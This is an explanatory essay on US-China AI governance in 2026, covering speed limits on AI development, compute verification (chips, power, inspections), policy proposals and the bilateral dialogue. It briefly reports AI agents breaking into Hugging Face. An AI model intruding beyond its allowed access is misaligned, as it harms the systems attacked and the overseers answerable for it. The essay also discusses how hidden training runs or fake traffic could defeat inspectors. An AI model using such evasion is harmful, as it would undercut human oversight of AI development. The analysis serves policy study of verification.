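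Amodei's claim is therefore reasonable if the United States wants to stay ahead and both countries comply. It is wrong if the aim is to gain a lead that no rival can ever close, since a speed limit would rule that out. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests that he thinks a lead in AI could be decisive. The Chinese government might welcome protection from being left far behind but, like any follower, would probably prefer a ceiling to a speed limit.

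### How far AI resembles missiles

Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to those caps while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other, which shows that rivals can limit a weapon without trusting each other or giving it up.

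The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit nuclear weapons partly because each could count the other's missiles. Satellites photographed missile silos, and under later treaties inspectors visited bases and factories. A training run is harder to recognize, and Anthropic's June report, which Goldstein quotes, notes that its inputs are "general purpose". The same chips can train a dangerous model, recommend films or forecast the weather. A better algorithm is even harder to detect, since a researcher can memorize it and take it elsewhere.

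Small violations of missile treaties mattered less than small violations of an AI agreement might. A country that could already destroy its enemy many times over gained little from hiding ten more missiles, because the enemy could still retaliate. A country might gain much more from a hidden AI project if the AI's improvements compounded.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers held by the United States and the Soviet Union but did not limit warheads, and both countries then fitted several warheads to individual missiles. Developers under a limit on computing power could similarly build more capable AI with the same chips by improving their algorithms.

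### What inspectors could see

Verification would have to rely mostly on monitoring physical equipment. Chips are the best place to start because few companies can make advanced ones. Goldstein notes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production, and thinks governments could not enforce a pause without monitoring this supply chain.

| What inspectors could check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
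| Chips | Factory and sales records; counts in data centres | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what owners do with them |
| Electricity | Grid records; satellite images of power lines and cooling equipment | Small sites, and whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Type of computing work | Activity records from the chips or the network between them | Work on hidden chips, and the purpose of a job |
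| Research inside companies | Interviews and office access | Secret teams, and ideas that leave no record |

Large projects would be hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of the chips that leading developers used in 2024 draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Running efficiently, they could complete 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about a month. A run one tenth that size would need 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts for the same month, and would not stand out in an ordinary commercial data centre. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below California's threshold.

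Automated research is harder to recognise than a large training run. Thousands of AI agents that write code and discuss experiments use chips in much the same way as a busy chatbot service. An inspector might notice that a chatbot's answers leave the data centre while the agents' work mostly stays inside. But a company that wanted to cheat could send out fake traffic, and some honest companies also run agents for their own use.

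Inspectors would have until the cheater gained a decisive lead to catch a violation. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a hidden project in any month. If the project needs a year to succeed, they have a 72% chance of catching it in time (1 − 0.9¹²). If AI shortens the project to six months, their chance falls to 47%. Verification therefore works best if it begins before automation has greatly accelerated research.

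In the article that Stuff republished, two computer scientists at the University of Galway call for a right to inspect AI companies because, they say, an unreleased model could already be improving itself beyond human control. Inspections could reveal more than power meters do, but they would also be the hardest check for Washington or Beijing to accept, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

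### Building the tools before a treaty

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to develop verification technology now, so that a future president could choose to use it. In its August report, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would build prototypes, set up hardware for others to test their ideas on, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would start their own research programmes.

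The consortium would also coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could use it to test whether an outsider can confirm what its chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. They could ask one team to hide a forbidden training run and another to find it. A failure during these tests would do far less harm than a failure after two governments already relied on the method for their security.

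A Chinese official might reasonably distrust monitoring equipment designed by the US Commerce Department and American companies, because it might contain a back door for spies or fail to detect American cheating. Americans would have the same doubts about Chinese equipment. Both sides would probably need to examine the design and build or choose some of the parts themselves. IFP partly allows for this by recommending that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI.

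IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring computing power abroad, much as they once used satellites to count missile silos. This would not require China's consent. However, an agency that suspected a hidden project might be unable to show its proof without revealing its methods.

IFP responds to Bessent's objection by proposing to lengthen the American lead, which would give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks. Seven of its 23 recommendations serve this aim, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines and better protection of model weights against theft. With a longer lead, the United States would lose less by slowing down, but some of these measures could make an agreement harder to reach. They give China a reason to see safety talks as another way of holding it back, and to build its own chips, which would not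 appear in American sales records. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own.

### The dialogue in late 2026

The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

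In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for reporting AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that both sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same senior officials were therefore discussing both AI and tariffs. That gives AI safety the attention of powerful people, but also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for something unrelated.

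Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel at the White House that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which were almost identical, though the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two sides promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold the next exchange in November ("by November" in the American version).

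On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This covers part of Amodei's second level, though exchanging methods is much easier than testing each other's models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

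The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, a quick call from Washington might have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, so Washington could not have explained it to Beijing before then. For the channel to work quickly, companies must also report incidents to their governments quickly.

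In September, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

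Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said they did agree that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

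The Shenzhen agreement is close to Amodei's first level. It is narrow, both countries benefit from it, and neither can easily check that the other is complying. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". He therefore accepts that the two countries can agree on some limits while they race, which his September argument did not mention. But the agreement is little evidence that they could agree on a speed limit, because a speed limit would greatly affect competition.

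As of early December, no public report had confirmed that the separate November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Chinese officials and researchers want

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete and should keep the technology under human control, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He proposed further dialogue and joint work against misuse. This suggests that China is willing to talk, but Xi did not offer to slow down Chinese developers. "Human control" could mean that an officer approves each missile launch, or that people can still correct an AI that is building its successor. Goldstein suspects that China is interested in safeguards largely because they would weaken the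 American lead.

Chinese researchers have gone into more detail. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event hosted by the Chinese government, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) in November. The report's three leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from several Western organisations. The report does not represent any country's position, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts can publicly endorse than of government policy.

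Qiao and colleagues list deception, self-replication and loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the catastrophic risks. They consider crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing, because these already cause harm and researchers do not yet understand what might trigger a catastrophe. For risks that would be hard to reverse, they want developers to test models before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to take over from a system or shut it down. They also want countries to coordinate on verifying one another's safety commitments.

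American supporters of pacing could accept nearly all of this. But the executive summary does not mention recursive self-improvement (RSI), and tests before deployment could miss models that a company uses only for its own research. Qiao and colleagues also examined how prepared 24 countries were and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so many governments might have little to send through an international alert system.

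### The call from other heads of state

Other governments also have reason to act, since they would suffer from a loss of control but do not control how fast the race goes. On 28 September, a group of heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on the Finnish president's website, calling for countries to manage the risks of AI internationally. World leaders had also called for a new international governance institution, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

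Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the statement as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies cannot manage these risks alone. But he wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of RSI until researchers have made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already urged this. Brakel also insisted that governments must not give the companies a "liability shield" in return for cooperating.

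His objection is serious because an international institution could take years to create, while the leading developers release new models weeks or months apart. Foreign governments could act sooner by making access to their markets depend on limits, or by using their place in the chip supply chain. But they would probably have more influence over American companies, which earn a lot abroad, than over Chinese developers that sell mainly at home. Immediate pressure could therefore produce the one-sided slowdown that Bessent fears.

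Brakel answers that countries should invest in hardware verification at the same time, so that a later agreement could include both the United States and China. The longer the one-sided period lasted, the more of their lead American developers would lose. If verification took a year to develop and they worked at half speed until then, they would lose six months. If verification took decades, as it did for missiles, few American governments would be willing to wait.
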